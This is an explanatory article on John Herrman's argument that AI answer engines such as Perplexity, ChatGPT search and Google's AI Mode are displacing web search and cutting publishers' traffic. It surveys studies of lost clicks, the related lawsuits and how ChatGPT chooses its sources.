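# John Herrman on chatbots displacing web search: ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI browsers

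## Herrman's columns and how an answer engine differs from a search engine

John Herrman, a technology columnist for *New York* magazine, has argued since 2024 that the purpose of the web is changing because people who ask it questions now get answers instead of links. In his account, websites used to be where a search ended but are becoming raw material for AI companies, which collect and condense pages and show the result in their own products, often to people who never open the original site.

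The argument depends on the difference between a search engine and an answer engine. A search engine indexes web pages and returns a ranked list of links, as Google has done since 1998. An answer engine retrieves web pages and gives one answer based on them, usually with citations. A language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it, writes the answer. Perplexity, made by a San Francisco start-up of the same name, is an answer engine, and so is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, when it searches the web. Google now provides both links and written answers, often on the same page.

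Herrman writes for Intelligencer, the magazine's online section for politics, business and technology, and worked earlier at *The New York Times* and at The Awl, a small independent website about media and culture. In print his column has the title *Screen Time* (2024), and it ranges well beyond search; one installment followed the AI enthusiasts who spent August 2024 puzzling over an anonymous account's hints about OpenAI. Four columns carry the argument about search:

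- In June 2024 he wrote about Perplexity, which had published an AI-written article drawn from *Forbes* magazine's paywalled reporting.
- In May 2025 came New York magazine's *Google Is Burying the Web Alive*, on AI Mode, the chatbot-style search in which Google answers in a conversation and cites its sources.
- In August 2025 he turned to generative-engine optimization, or GEO, the trade of getting a brand or page into AI answers.
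- In October 2025 Intelligencer's *Why Sam Altman Really Wants You to Use OpenAI's New Browser* dealt with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with the chatbot built in.

Herrman is less sure of the outcome than the headline about burial suggests. In the AI Mode column, he did not assume that Google itself knew how its bet would turn out, and he called the company's push into AI products "substantially fear-driven, faith-based".

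### One question in a search engine

*A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025), a post on Google's blog, shows a prompt that asks, roughly, for ideas for a weekend in Nashville with friends who like food and music but would rather avoid the crowds.

A search engine does most of its work before the question arrives. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, fetches copies of billions of pages. Other software turns the copies into an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. When the query comes in, the engine looks up "Nashville", "events" and "weekend", finds the pages on all three lists, and ranks them, perhaps millions in all.

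Google made its name at this last step. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, treated a link as a vote for the page it points to, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had themselves collected many. "How good you are is determined by who links to you," Page said in 2001, in a remark that the London Review of Books (2025) reprints. The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by giving every page the same score at the start and recalculating until the scores stop moving. In its usual form the rule, called PageRank, is:

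PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to page p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The constant d, usually 0.85, is the chance that an imaginary reader follows a link instead of jumping to a page at random.

A web of three pages shows the effect. A Nashville newspaper links to a music club and a food blog, the club links to the blog, and the blog links back to the newspaper. The blog scores 0.40, the newspaper 0.39 and the club 0.21. The newspaper and the club have one incoming link each, but the newspaper scores almost twice as high because its link comes from the top-scoring page, which links to nothing else. The club gets only half of the newspaper's vote because the newspaper also links to the blog. Google has since added many other signals, but the principle that matters here is that the ranking drew on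 judgments people made when they built their own sites and chose what to link to.

The search engine then returns its list, and the user does the rest. TidBITS's *AI Answer Engines Are Worth Trying* (2025) breaks the user's part of a search into steps: reduce the question to keywords, look over the results, open the likeliest one, skim it and judge whether it is any good. The Nashville question would take several rounds, since no keyword captures "away from the crowds" well. The user might open the newspaper's events page, then the club's calendar, then the food blog. Each visit gives the site a chance to show an advertisement, sell a ticket or win a regular reader.

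### The same question in an answer engine

An answer engine accepts the whole rambling sentence. A language model first rewrites it as one or more queries that suit an index, such as "Nashville live music Saturday" and "Nashville neighborhood restaurants locals". AI Mode sends many such queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. The queries run against an index that a crawler has built in the old way, and the company either owns that index or pays another company for access. The answer engine therefore still needs crawling and ranking, but it adds a layer between the ranked pages and the person.

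In a typical design, software cuts the retrieved pages into passages and scores each one against the question. A common method converts the question and each passage into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. A passage about bluegrass in the back room of a grocery can then match a request for music off the beaten path, even though they share no keywords. The software then puts the highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. Engineers call this procedure retrieval-augmented generation. Without it, the model could draw only on its training, which ended before this weekend's bands were booked.

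The model then writes the answer, and the system attaches citations. In some designs, the model produces source numbers as it writes. In others, a separate step matches finished sentences to passages afterward. Either way, the model generates the wording. A citation shows where a sentence may have come from but doesn't guarantee that the page supports it.

OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT search in October 2024 with a question similar to the Nashville one. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's team asked about weekend events in San Francisco, and the app gave a summary list of activities taken from local news websites. When the team asked a follow-up question about restaurants, the app showed a map of places to eat. A user could plan a weekend this way without opening any websites.

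A search results page shows little more than titles and a line or two of text, so users have to leave it to get most of what they came for. An answer engine gives them the content first, followed by links. They may still click to check a fact or buy a ticket, but they can also ask a follow-up question on the same page. New York magazine wrote that many links in AI Mode remain as "footnotes and appendices rather than destinations". Budaraju (2026), a Google vice president, described the company's intentions differently in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, writing that Google keeps improving how its AI features show links so that people can find the sources they value.

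Search engines already gave some direct answers. Google put fact boxes beside its results from 2012 and extracts from web pages above them from 2014, and many people read those and went no further. But an extract works only when a page already contains the answer in a few lines, and nobody has published a page for these particular friends on this particular weekend. A language model can write one, so direct answers can now cover questions that used to take an evening of clicking, as well as simple facts like the height of a mountain.

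### What websites got in return for crawling

A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by placing a text file, robots.txt, on the site. Most owners let Google's crawler in because the copying did them little harm and the search engine sent them visitors. A newspaper could show those visitors advertisements or sell them subscriptions, and a hobbyist who just wanted readers got them. The arrangement held without a contract because both sides gained from it.

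Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul* (2026) describes the exchange as close to its end, with publishers ceasing to be destinations and becoming suppliers of information to Google's own product. (A zero-click search is one that ends without the user opening any result.) Google's crawler still copies publishers' pages, but the copies now help make visiting those pages unnecessary. Herrman wrote that Google "really is starving the web that supplies it with data", adding in parentheses that one might also call this putting the web out of its misery. He has no great nostalgia for the web that search built, but he argues that the new product depends on it. An executive at a news organization made the same point to Digiday, saying that technology companies "can't mine their essential resources into extinction".

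The AI companies reply that people prefer answers. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told a congress of news publishers that users increasingly want quick, conversational answers instead of "an inefficient list of ten blue links", Columbia Journalism Review reported. Reid (2025), Google's head of search, wrote in *AI in Search* that people who use AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, are happier with what they find and search more often. Both speak for companies that sell these products, but many people do use them. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode in May 2026, according to Digiday. The AI Overviews figure is poor evidence of preference, since Google shows them to people who only typed a query. The AI Mode figure is better evidence because users generally have to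 choose it, though Google has also begun to lead people there from a follow-up box in the Overviews.

### The products in order

The change took about three and a half years.

- **December 2022:** Perplexity opens its answer engine to the public, shortly after OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2024:** Google launches AI Overviews at I/O, its yearly conference for developers.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI adds web search to ChatGPT, at first mainly for paying subscribers.
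- **December 2024:** OpenAI opens the feature to everyone. Fortune (2024) quotes its product lead, Adam Fry, on a rollout to "hundreds of millions of users".
- **March 2025:** Google begins testing AI Mode, which Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) still presents as an experiment.
- **May 2025:** Google starts to roll out AI Mode across the United States.
- **July 2025:** Perplexity releases Comet, a browser with its assistant built in.
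- **October 21, 2025:** OpenAI announces Atlas, with an "Ask ChatGPT" sidebar for questions about whatever page is open, as described in Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).
- **May 19, 2026:** Google announces a redesigned search box that takes long, conversational questions, and calls it the biggest change to the box in 25 years.

The new box did not make AI Mode the default, and links still appear below the summaries. A year earlier, Herrman had guessed at something like this, "a jumble of widgets and modules" tied together by AI-written text, because a clean break would endanger Google's advertising income. But Meghna Chakrabarti, host of the radio program On Point, told listeners in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* (2026) that Google had left the search business for the answer business. In late October 2026, Google's shares fell more than 12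 percent in a day. Battelle, in his blog series *Future of Search*, interpreted the fall as investors recognizing that the company's core business is vulnerable in the move to answer engines. A one-day fall is good evidence of what investors fear, but much weaker evidence of how people search.

### Who pays Herrman

Herrman's employer, Vox Media, the parent of *New York* until the summer of 2026, had financial reasons both to favor OpenAI and to oppose answer engines, including ChatGPT. In 2024 it licensed its content to OpenAI for training models and for display in the company's products, a deal Herrman disclosed in his Perplexity column that June. OpenAI had by then signed similar agreements with News Corp, Axel Springer and other large publishers, so for companies of that size a license fee could make up for some of the lost visitors. But Vox Media also made money from visitors to its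 sites, many of whom came through Google, and it stood to lose some of them to answer engines.

Vox Media then broke up. On May 5, 2026, Bloomberg's *James Murdoch Offers $300 Million for NY Magazine, Podcasts* (2026) reported advanced talks over part of the business, and the two sides announced a deal later that month, in the same week as Google's new search box. Noveck's *James Murdoch vows ‘ambitious journalism and agenda-setting conversations’* (2026) described the purchase as about half of the company, consisting of *New York* and its websites, the podcast network and the news site Vox. Digiday linked the sale to dependence on web traffic, writing that Vox and BuzzFeed had built their houses "upon the sand". In June, the publisher Penske bought The Verge, Eater and most of the other remaining brands, according to Knapp's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*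 (2026).

Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's private holding company, completed its purchase of *New York* in July 2026 and runs the magazine through a new subsidiary that has kept the name Vox Media. Lupa did not mention the OpenAI license in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the license still covers Herrman's writing.

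## Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and the loss of visits to websites

### The Forbes article and the Srinivas interview

The article that prompted Herrman's June 2024 column was about former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's secret drone project. Perplexity made it from a *Forbes* scoop using Perplexity Pages, which was then a new tool for turning research into articles for others to read. The article repeated passages from *Forbes* word for word and included a lightly altered *Forbes* graphic.

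The article never named *Forbes*. It credited the magazine only through icon-sized links, which mixed the original stories with other sites' rewrites of them. Perplexity promoted the piece on its Discover page, sent it to users' phones as an alert, and turned it into a podcast and a YouTube video. In Forbes' *Why Perplexity's Cynical Theft Represents Everything That Could Go Wrong With AI* (2024), Randall Lane, the magazine's chief content officer, complained that the video outranked all of *Forbes*' own coverage of the subject in Google search. Google was also drawing on Perplexity's Pages for its AI Overviews, according to The Decoder's *It's perplexing how Perplexity's CEO feels about journalism and his own product*.

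Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, first conceded that the product had "rough edges". Later, in a post on X, he pointed to the traffic that Perplexity sent to publishers. Alexandra Levine, a *Forbes* reporter, replied that by the magazine's own count Perplexity supplied 0.014 percent of its visitors, making it the 54th-largest source of referrals. The figure shows how little traffic *Forbes* got in return, but it is weak evidence of how often Perplexity's readers click, because Perplexity was still small. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business* that it had about 85 million visits worldwide that May.

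Herrman had interviewed Srinivas in February 2024, before Pages existed, and the interview matters more to his argument than the copied passages do. Srinivas told him that the app reads websites in real time, so that "the human labor of browsing is being automated." Herrman asked what this meant for publishers that depend on visitors. Srinivas replied that people would still read their work, but "in a different way where you're not getting actual visits". Herrman objected that publishers can't survive on credit alone. Thinking aloud, Srinivas suggested that a citation might build a publisher's brand and that someone should work out its dollar value so that advertisers would know what to pay. Herrman concluded that Perplexity had no plan for paying publishers and didn't regard the problem as its own.

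Herrman also considers the defenses open to Perplexity. Its answers somewhat resemble the blurbs under Google's links, Wikipedia also compiles what other people have found out, and human journalists have rewritten one another's scoops for decades. He finds none of this convincing, mainly because Perplexity invites further questions and summarizes more pages to answer them, until the user has read something close to a full article without leaving. Perplexity's Pages feature weakened the defenses further because it produced finished articles for the public.

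The comparison with human aggregation is the hardest to dismiss. Herrman himself calls the older arrangements "already brutal" and complains that Perplexity gives back even less. Srinivas told O'Brien that his company was an aggregator that gave "the right attribution", and that it had made its sources more prominent the same day *Forbes* complained. Lane replied that a company calling itself a search engine was "acting like a media company".

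### Revenue sharing and lawsuits

During the *Forbes* dispute, Perplexity disclosed that it wanted to give publishers part of its advertising revenue whenever an answer drew on their work. It started such a program in July 2024, with *Time*, *Fortune* and *Der Spiegel* among the first members. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription that passes 80 percent of its revenue to publishers, with $42.5 million set aside at the start. Comet Plus pays for citations and the work of AI agents as well as human visits, so it is at least an attempt to answer the question Srinivas could not answer in February 2024.

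Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024, and *The New York Times* followed in December 2025. Penske, which later bought The Verge, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that the publishers' challenges to AI Overviews had stalled by late October 2026. Meanwhile, Google had begun testing licensing deals and payments.

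### "Google Is Burying the Web Alive"

A year after the Perplexity column, Herrman made a similar case against Google, which had just called AI Overviews "one of the most successful launches in Search in the past decade". He thought this was almost certainly true but not very informative, since Google had put the summaries above everything else for everyone.

Herrman argues that AI Overviews push links down the page, and that AI Mode then reduces most of them to footnotes, because it answers at length and prompts the user to ask more. This lets Google keep more of people's attention and sell advertising against it, while the sites it depends on lose visitors. Herrman thinks Google will accept that if it has to: "It'll do anything to win the AI race."

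Google changed AI Mode's footnotes in December 2025, adding more links within sentences, along with short explanations of why a page might be worth opening, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025).

Herrman forecast that Google search would stay a mixed page closer to AI Overviews than to AI Mode. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described a plan that fits this forecast fairly well. On a podcast quoted by Growth Memo, he said AI Mode would stay in a separate tab, "but as features work, we'll keep migrating it to the main page".

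The redesign of May 2026 mostly supported Herrman's view of the layout, since it kept links below the summaries. According to *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026), a Google vice president told The Verge that a question in ordinary language would "reliably" bring up an AI Overview. But Herrman had treated AI Overviews and AI Mode as alternatives, and Google has been merging them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in August 2026 that for some queries the Overview now expands by itself into a much fuller answer, with a box for the next question already open and the ten blue links far below. The page is still a mixture, but much more of it comes from AI Mode than a year before.

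His reason for the forecast, Google's need to protect its advertising, has held up less well. Newsday's *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out* (2026) reports that Google has designed "conversational discovery ads" to sit inside AI answers. These may include a chat agent, so that the user doesn't have to visit the advertiser's site. If those ads earn as much as the old ones, Google won't need to keep the old search page to protect its advertising.

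### Counting the missing clicks

The most widely quoted numbers come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults during March 2025, who typed 68,879 different queries into Google. In April the researchers collected the results pages for those queries, found an AI Overview on about 18 percent, and worked out what each person had done after searching.

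People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of their visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15 percent of their visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview about 1 percent of the time. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether, at 26 percent against 16 percent. For 1,000 searches, those rates give:

| | Searches | Clicks on ordinary results | Clicks on cited sources |
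|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI Overview | 180 | 14 | 2 |
| Without one | 820 | 123 | none |
| Total | 1,000 | 137 | 2 |

At the 15 percent rate, the 180 searches would have produced 27 clicks instead of 16, so the loss is 11 clicks out of a possible 150, or about 7 percent. Clicks roughly halve on searches with an Overview, but these are fewer than a fifth of all searches, so the total falls much less. The loss grows as Google shows more Overviews.

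Even the 7 percent figure is right only if the Overviews caused the difference, which Chapekis and colleagues don't claim. AI Overviews appear more often on long queries and on questions, and people who search that way may need fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each panelist's habits, but such controls can't capture everything a person wanted to know. The researchers also collected the pages some weeks after the searches, so a few panelists probably saw a different page from the one collected.

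The market research firm SparkToro arrived at a much larger number, calculating that as many as 68 percent of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website, as reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. This is the total share of such searches, not a change over time, and it includes people who rephrased their query, gave up, or got the weather from a box that Google has shown for years. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that 31.1 percent of Google queries in desktop records from October 2024 to July 2025 led to a visit elsewhere, so about 69 percent did not. The two methods differ too much for the similar results to prove that nothing changed in between, but most Google searches were evidently ending without a visit before 2026.

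The zero-click rate for search terms with AI Overviews moved in Google's favor, falling from more than 45 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent that October, according to data from the marketing software company Semrush cited in AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. AdExchanger suggests that people may be clicking more as they get used to the summaries. But the rate could also have fallen without anyone changing their habits. Over the same months, Semrush found that the share of Overviews on navigational searches, where someone types the name of a site in order to reach it, rose from under 1 percent to about 10 percent, and people nearly always click after those searches.

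### Telling AI answers apart from other causes

Publishers usually compare their own traffic before and after AI Overviews. DMG Media, owner of the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent, Abu-Fadel reported. The Dispatch, using Similarweb data, reported that Google referrals fell 27.9 percent at CNN and 23.9 percent at Fox News between May 2024, when AI Overviews arrived in the United States, and May 2025. But Google had also been changing its rankings since 2022 to favor writers with direct experience of their subject, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

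Comparing click-through rates at the same ranking helps rule out a fall in ranking as the cause. Digiday reported that a trade body for British magazine publishers found that many members' click-through rates had dropped by 10 to 25 percent in a year even where their rankings hadn't changed, though the members had chosen that evidence for a regulator. The marketing agency Seer Interactive, in figures relayed by UCLA Anderson Review, found that clicks had also fallen 41 percent in a year on queries with no AI Overview, so something besides the Overviews must explain that decline.

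A randomized experiment addresses the problem because both groups use Google in the same weeks, with the same rankings. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For one group, the extension deleted AI Overviews as pages loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95 percent of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

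The two groups made 70,132 searches in two weeks, and about 42 percent triggered an Overview. On those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks on outside websites per search when the Overview was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown, a fall of 38 percent. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54 to 72 percent. The groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8 percent.

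In 1,000 searches of this kind, about 420 would show an Overview and lose 0.23 clicks each, or 97 clicks in all. Without Overviews, the 1,000 searches would have brought roughly 620 clicks, so websites lose between 15 and 16 percent of their clicks. That is about twice the loss in the Pew example, mostly because Overviews appeared on more than twice the share of searches.

Clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 when the Overview was at the top of the page, but hardly changed when it was lower. Google chooses the position, so this comparison is not itself randomized, but it fits Herrman's point about pushing links down. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably. The participants came from a paid research site and used Chrome on desktop computers, while many Google users search mostly on phones, so the exact percentages may not hold for Google users in general.

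AI Mode is harder to test because people try to avoid it. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode for every search, but many participants uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so the researchers treat the low click rate among those who stayed as exploratory. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) summarizes a separate experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues with 1,100 people. Removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. People limited to AI Mode trusted the information less and were less satisfied, and more of them turned to rival search engines. This is the best evidence so far for Herrman's claim that AI Mode buries links more deeply than Overviews do. It also suggests that people might resist the clean break he thought Google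 would avoid.

Experiments last for weeks and can't measure traffic to a whole website. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) instead used Google's staggered release of AI Overviews. American users got the feature by default in May 2024, and users in Germany and France got it no earlier than 2025. The researchers compared visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. English traffic fell by 5.45 percent relative to German and 4.82 percent relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

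The comparison controls for anything that affected all three languages equally, such as a ranking change made everywhere at once, but not for a change that Google made only to English results. The estimate probably understates the effect on Americans, who make up only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic. An earlier estimate of about 15 percent still circulates, for example in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), but the revised figure of about 5 percent should replace it.

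Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, seems to overstate the loss in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (2026), where he writes that Google "has basically stopped sending people to websites", including his own. Some sites may have lost nearly all their visits from Google, but the Agarwal and Sen experiment still found an average of about one click for every two searches.

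### Visits from chatbots

Publishers might recover some of the loss if chatbots sent readers to them, as Srinivas had said Perplexity did. Columbia Journalism Review reported that TollBit, a marketplace where AI companies pay publishers for content, found in February 2025 that AI search bots sent 95.7 percent less click-through traffic than ordinary Google search. TollBit stands to gain from a low figure, since it offers publishers payment as an alternative to traffic.

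Shi and colleagues, who have no such interest, found a smaller but still wide gap. Only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions in their desktop records led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it in ten months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT as a search tool, because some of those people were drafting letters or checking code and had no website to visit, but it does reflect the traffic that websites receive. Sites that depend on advertising also got a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites got a larger share. ChatGPT sent publishers 1.2 billion visits between September and November 2025, 52 percent more than a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures in AdExchanger.

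Chatbots can also reduce visits to websites by replacing searches. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht that identified 2,041 people in a panel of American desktop users who started using a chatbot in 2022 or 2023. Their searching didn't change for about five months, then declined, eventually by 21.7 percent, as they stopped asking search engines questions but kept using them to find sites by name. Visits to the 500 biggest websites held up, while browser requests to some 4.5 million mostly small ones fell by 41.8 percent.

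People who take up chatbots may differ from those who don't, and Padilla and colleagues could only compare early adopters with later ones. Shi and colleagues had a better test because households did not choose the date, February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Among households already using ChatGPT without an account, conventional searches did not fall measurably overall, but they fell by about 36 percent in households that had searched little before. Chatbots are replacing search, but on this evidence unevenly.

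*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) quotes data from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, showing that in mid-2025 Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back. This ratio is a less reliable measure of lost readers than a count of clicks, because it rises when the crawler copies more pages as well as when Google sends fewer people.

### Google's reply

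Google's head of search blamed reports of steep losses in visits to websites on "flawed methodologies". In August 2025 she wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total clicks from Google's ordinary results to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that the clicks had become more valuable. She defined a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly come back to the results.

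The post may well be accurate, but it gave no figures by website, country or kind of query, so outsiders could not check it. Reid also wrote that people were searching more than ever, and if searches rise while clicks stay level, each search must produce fewer clicks. A stable total can also hide large shifts in traffic between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews, which often cite Reddit, while Wikipedia was losing visits.

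The claim about quality is easier to test. Agarwal and Sen measured how quickly people left the sites they had clicked on and how long they stayed, and found no difference between those who saw AI Overviews and those who didn't. People who saw the summaries also didn't rate their searches as better or find information more easily. The Overviews didn't lead people to search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

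On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let British publishers keep their content out of its AI search features and to credit them with clear links in its AI answers, UCLA Anderson Review reported. Google has up to nine months to comply. Stronach noted in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* that Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns for publishers, objected that the rules give them no way to get paid. Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out would bring readers back. Only about 8 percent of the clicks in their data came from citations inside the Overviews, so a publisher that opts out would lose few clicks, but Google could still put a summary of other sites' pages above the publisher's link.

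## ChatGPT search: the sources, reliability and manipulation of its answers

### From a question to a few sources

Answer engines send websites so few readers that many companies now care more about appearing in the answer than about getting the click. Herrman wrote about GEO, the trade that helps companies appear in these answers, in *SEO Is Dead. Say Hello to GEO.* (August 2025). Many GEO practitioners come from search-engine optimization (SEO), the work of making pages rank higher in search results. They need to know where ChatGPT gets its material, which OpenAI has explained only in outline.

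ChatGPT often answers from its training alone, without searching the web. MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* reports that, in data from American users, ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5 percent of queries in February 2026, down from 46 percent in late 2024.

When ChatGPT does search, it first rewrites the question. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After looking at the results, it might search for one of these drugs by name, using "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never typed that name, so query fan-out can bring in pages that match the original question poorly.

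Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, ran 651 questions about home internet service through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT turned each question into about four short search queries, and 28 percent of the queries contained a brand that the user hadn't named. Two runs of the same question on the same day had almost no queries in common.

The software then has to merge several lists of results. Rudzki, in *ChatGPT built its own search index*, suggests that OpenAI uses a common method called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each page a score:

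score(p) = Σ 1/(k + rank of p)

The sum runs over the lists that contain page p, and k is a constant, usually 60. Suppose one list ranks pages by matching words and another by similar meaning. A page ranked third on one list and fourth on the other scores 1/63 + 1/64, or about 0.031. A page that tops one list but is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The method therefore favors pages that do fairly well on several lists. Similarly, Chen and Koudas found that the odds of ChatGPT citing a page were about eleven times higher when several of its searches returned that page.

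ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44 percent of the pages at the top of its merged list but under 4 percent of those in places 11 to 20. Part of that gap comes from reading order. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a source 60 percent of the time when it came first and 43 percent when it came last.

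The model usually makes this choice without opening the pages. Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), based on 1,249 answers captured that July, found that ChatGPT typically receives a page's title, its address and about 200 characters of text. ChatGPT opened slightly more than one page in 80, and none for free users. OpenAI's crawler takes those 200 characters from the top of the page before anyone asks a question, so a trial result in the fifth paragraph of an article about CHS-114 may never reach the model.

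### ChatGPT's search suppliers

Herrman's column reported a test by Abhishek Iyer, who used decoy pages to find out whose index ChatGPT was searching. As Search Engine Roundtable described it, Iyer made up a word, put it on a page that nothing linked to, and submitted the page only to Google for indexing. ChatGPT Plus, a paid version, soon recognized the word, and Iyer concluded that it was using Google's results. OpenAI did not specifically deny this, and Google declined to comment. Solis reached the same conclusion in *Confirmed* after a similar test with a new page on her own site.

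A few decoys can show that ChatGPT had access to Google's results, but not how often it used them. That August, Palazzolo's *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity* named OpenAI as a customer of SerpApi, an Austin start-up that scrapes (automatically collects) Google's results and sells them. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT’s answers came from Google Search after all* reported that OpenAI used the service for fast-changing subjects such as news, sports and finance.

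Better evidence appeared in 2026, when the data that ChatGPT sent to a user's browser from May 21 to July 21 identified the supplier of each search result. Resoneo found four supplier labels. One, Labrador, was OpenAI's own index, and at least two of the others marked scraped Google results. To check the larger of these, Bright, Resoneo ran the same queries on Google and Bing. A third of Bright's URLs were on Google's first page, and a twentieth were on Bing's. When Google also returned the page, nine in ten titles were identical.

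The mix of sources depended on the type of account and the question. For free users, Labrador supplied nearly all the results on stable subjects, while Google supplied about half of those on live news. In the paid "thinking" mode, which takes longer and searches more widely, about three-quarters of results came from Google. Iyer was right that ChatGPT used Google, but most people use the free version, which by 2026 mostly searched OpenAI's own index.

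There are other suppliers too. OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing as a supplier for its business and university accounts, and Rudzki counts at least eight outside sources, including Yelp and Tripadvisor. Both Resoneo and Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, work in GEO, but other people could inspect the same labels until OpenAI removed them in July. Outsiders now have to guess the supplier from the format of the results.

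Chen and Koudas found that 97 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Ahrefs' *ChatGPT May Scrape Google, but the Results Don't Match* had also reported that the two services' sources differ. The overlap was probably so low because Chen and Koudas used a small model through the developer interface, which may search much as the free version does.

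A rival that depends on Google's search results can lose access to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in Google's antitrust case that OpenAI asked for access to Google's search data in July 2024 and Google refused, The Information reported. According to Rudzki's account of the testimony, OpenAI would need at least five years to find out whether it could answer every query from its own index, even with Google's data.

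Google has since tried to stop the scraping. It sued SerpApi in December 2025. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of bypassing security measures that protect others' copyrighted content. The court dismissed the complaint in July 2026. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google lost again in November and had 21 days to amend its complaint.

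OpenAI may also get lawful access to Google's search data. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google broke antitrust law, wrote in September 2025 that the size of Google's index gave it "a key competitive advantage" over newcomers such as ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. In December, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) set out remedies that include requiring Google to disclose information about the index and supply search results to competitors. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In Europe, Google has asked a court to suspend an order to open its search data to OpenAI and rival search engines, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

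As long as ChatGPT's paid mode draws on results from Google, its competitor, it will have trouble finding sites that Google ranks poorly, so Google's ranking still matters to publishers.

### What gets a page into an answer

Marketers told Herrman that chatbots favor lists, tables, short passages they can cite without the surrounding text, and brands that people mention on Reddit and Wikipedia. Chatbots send few visitors to websites, but those visitors may be valuable. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) quotes one analysis in which visitors from AI search bought something or signed up 23 times as often as visitors from ordinary search.

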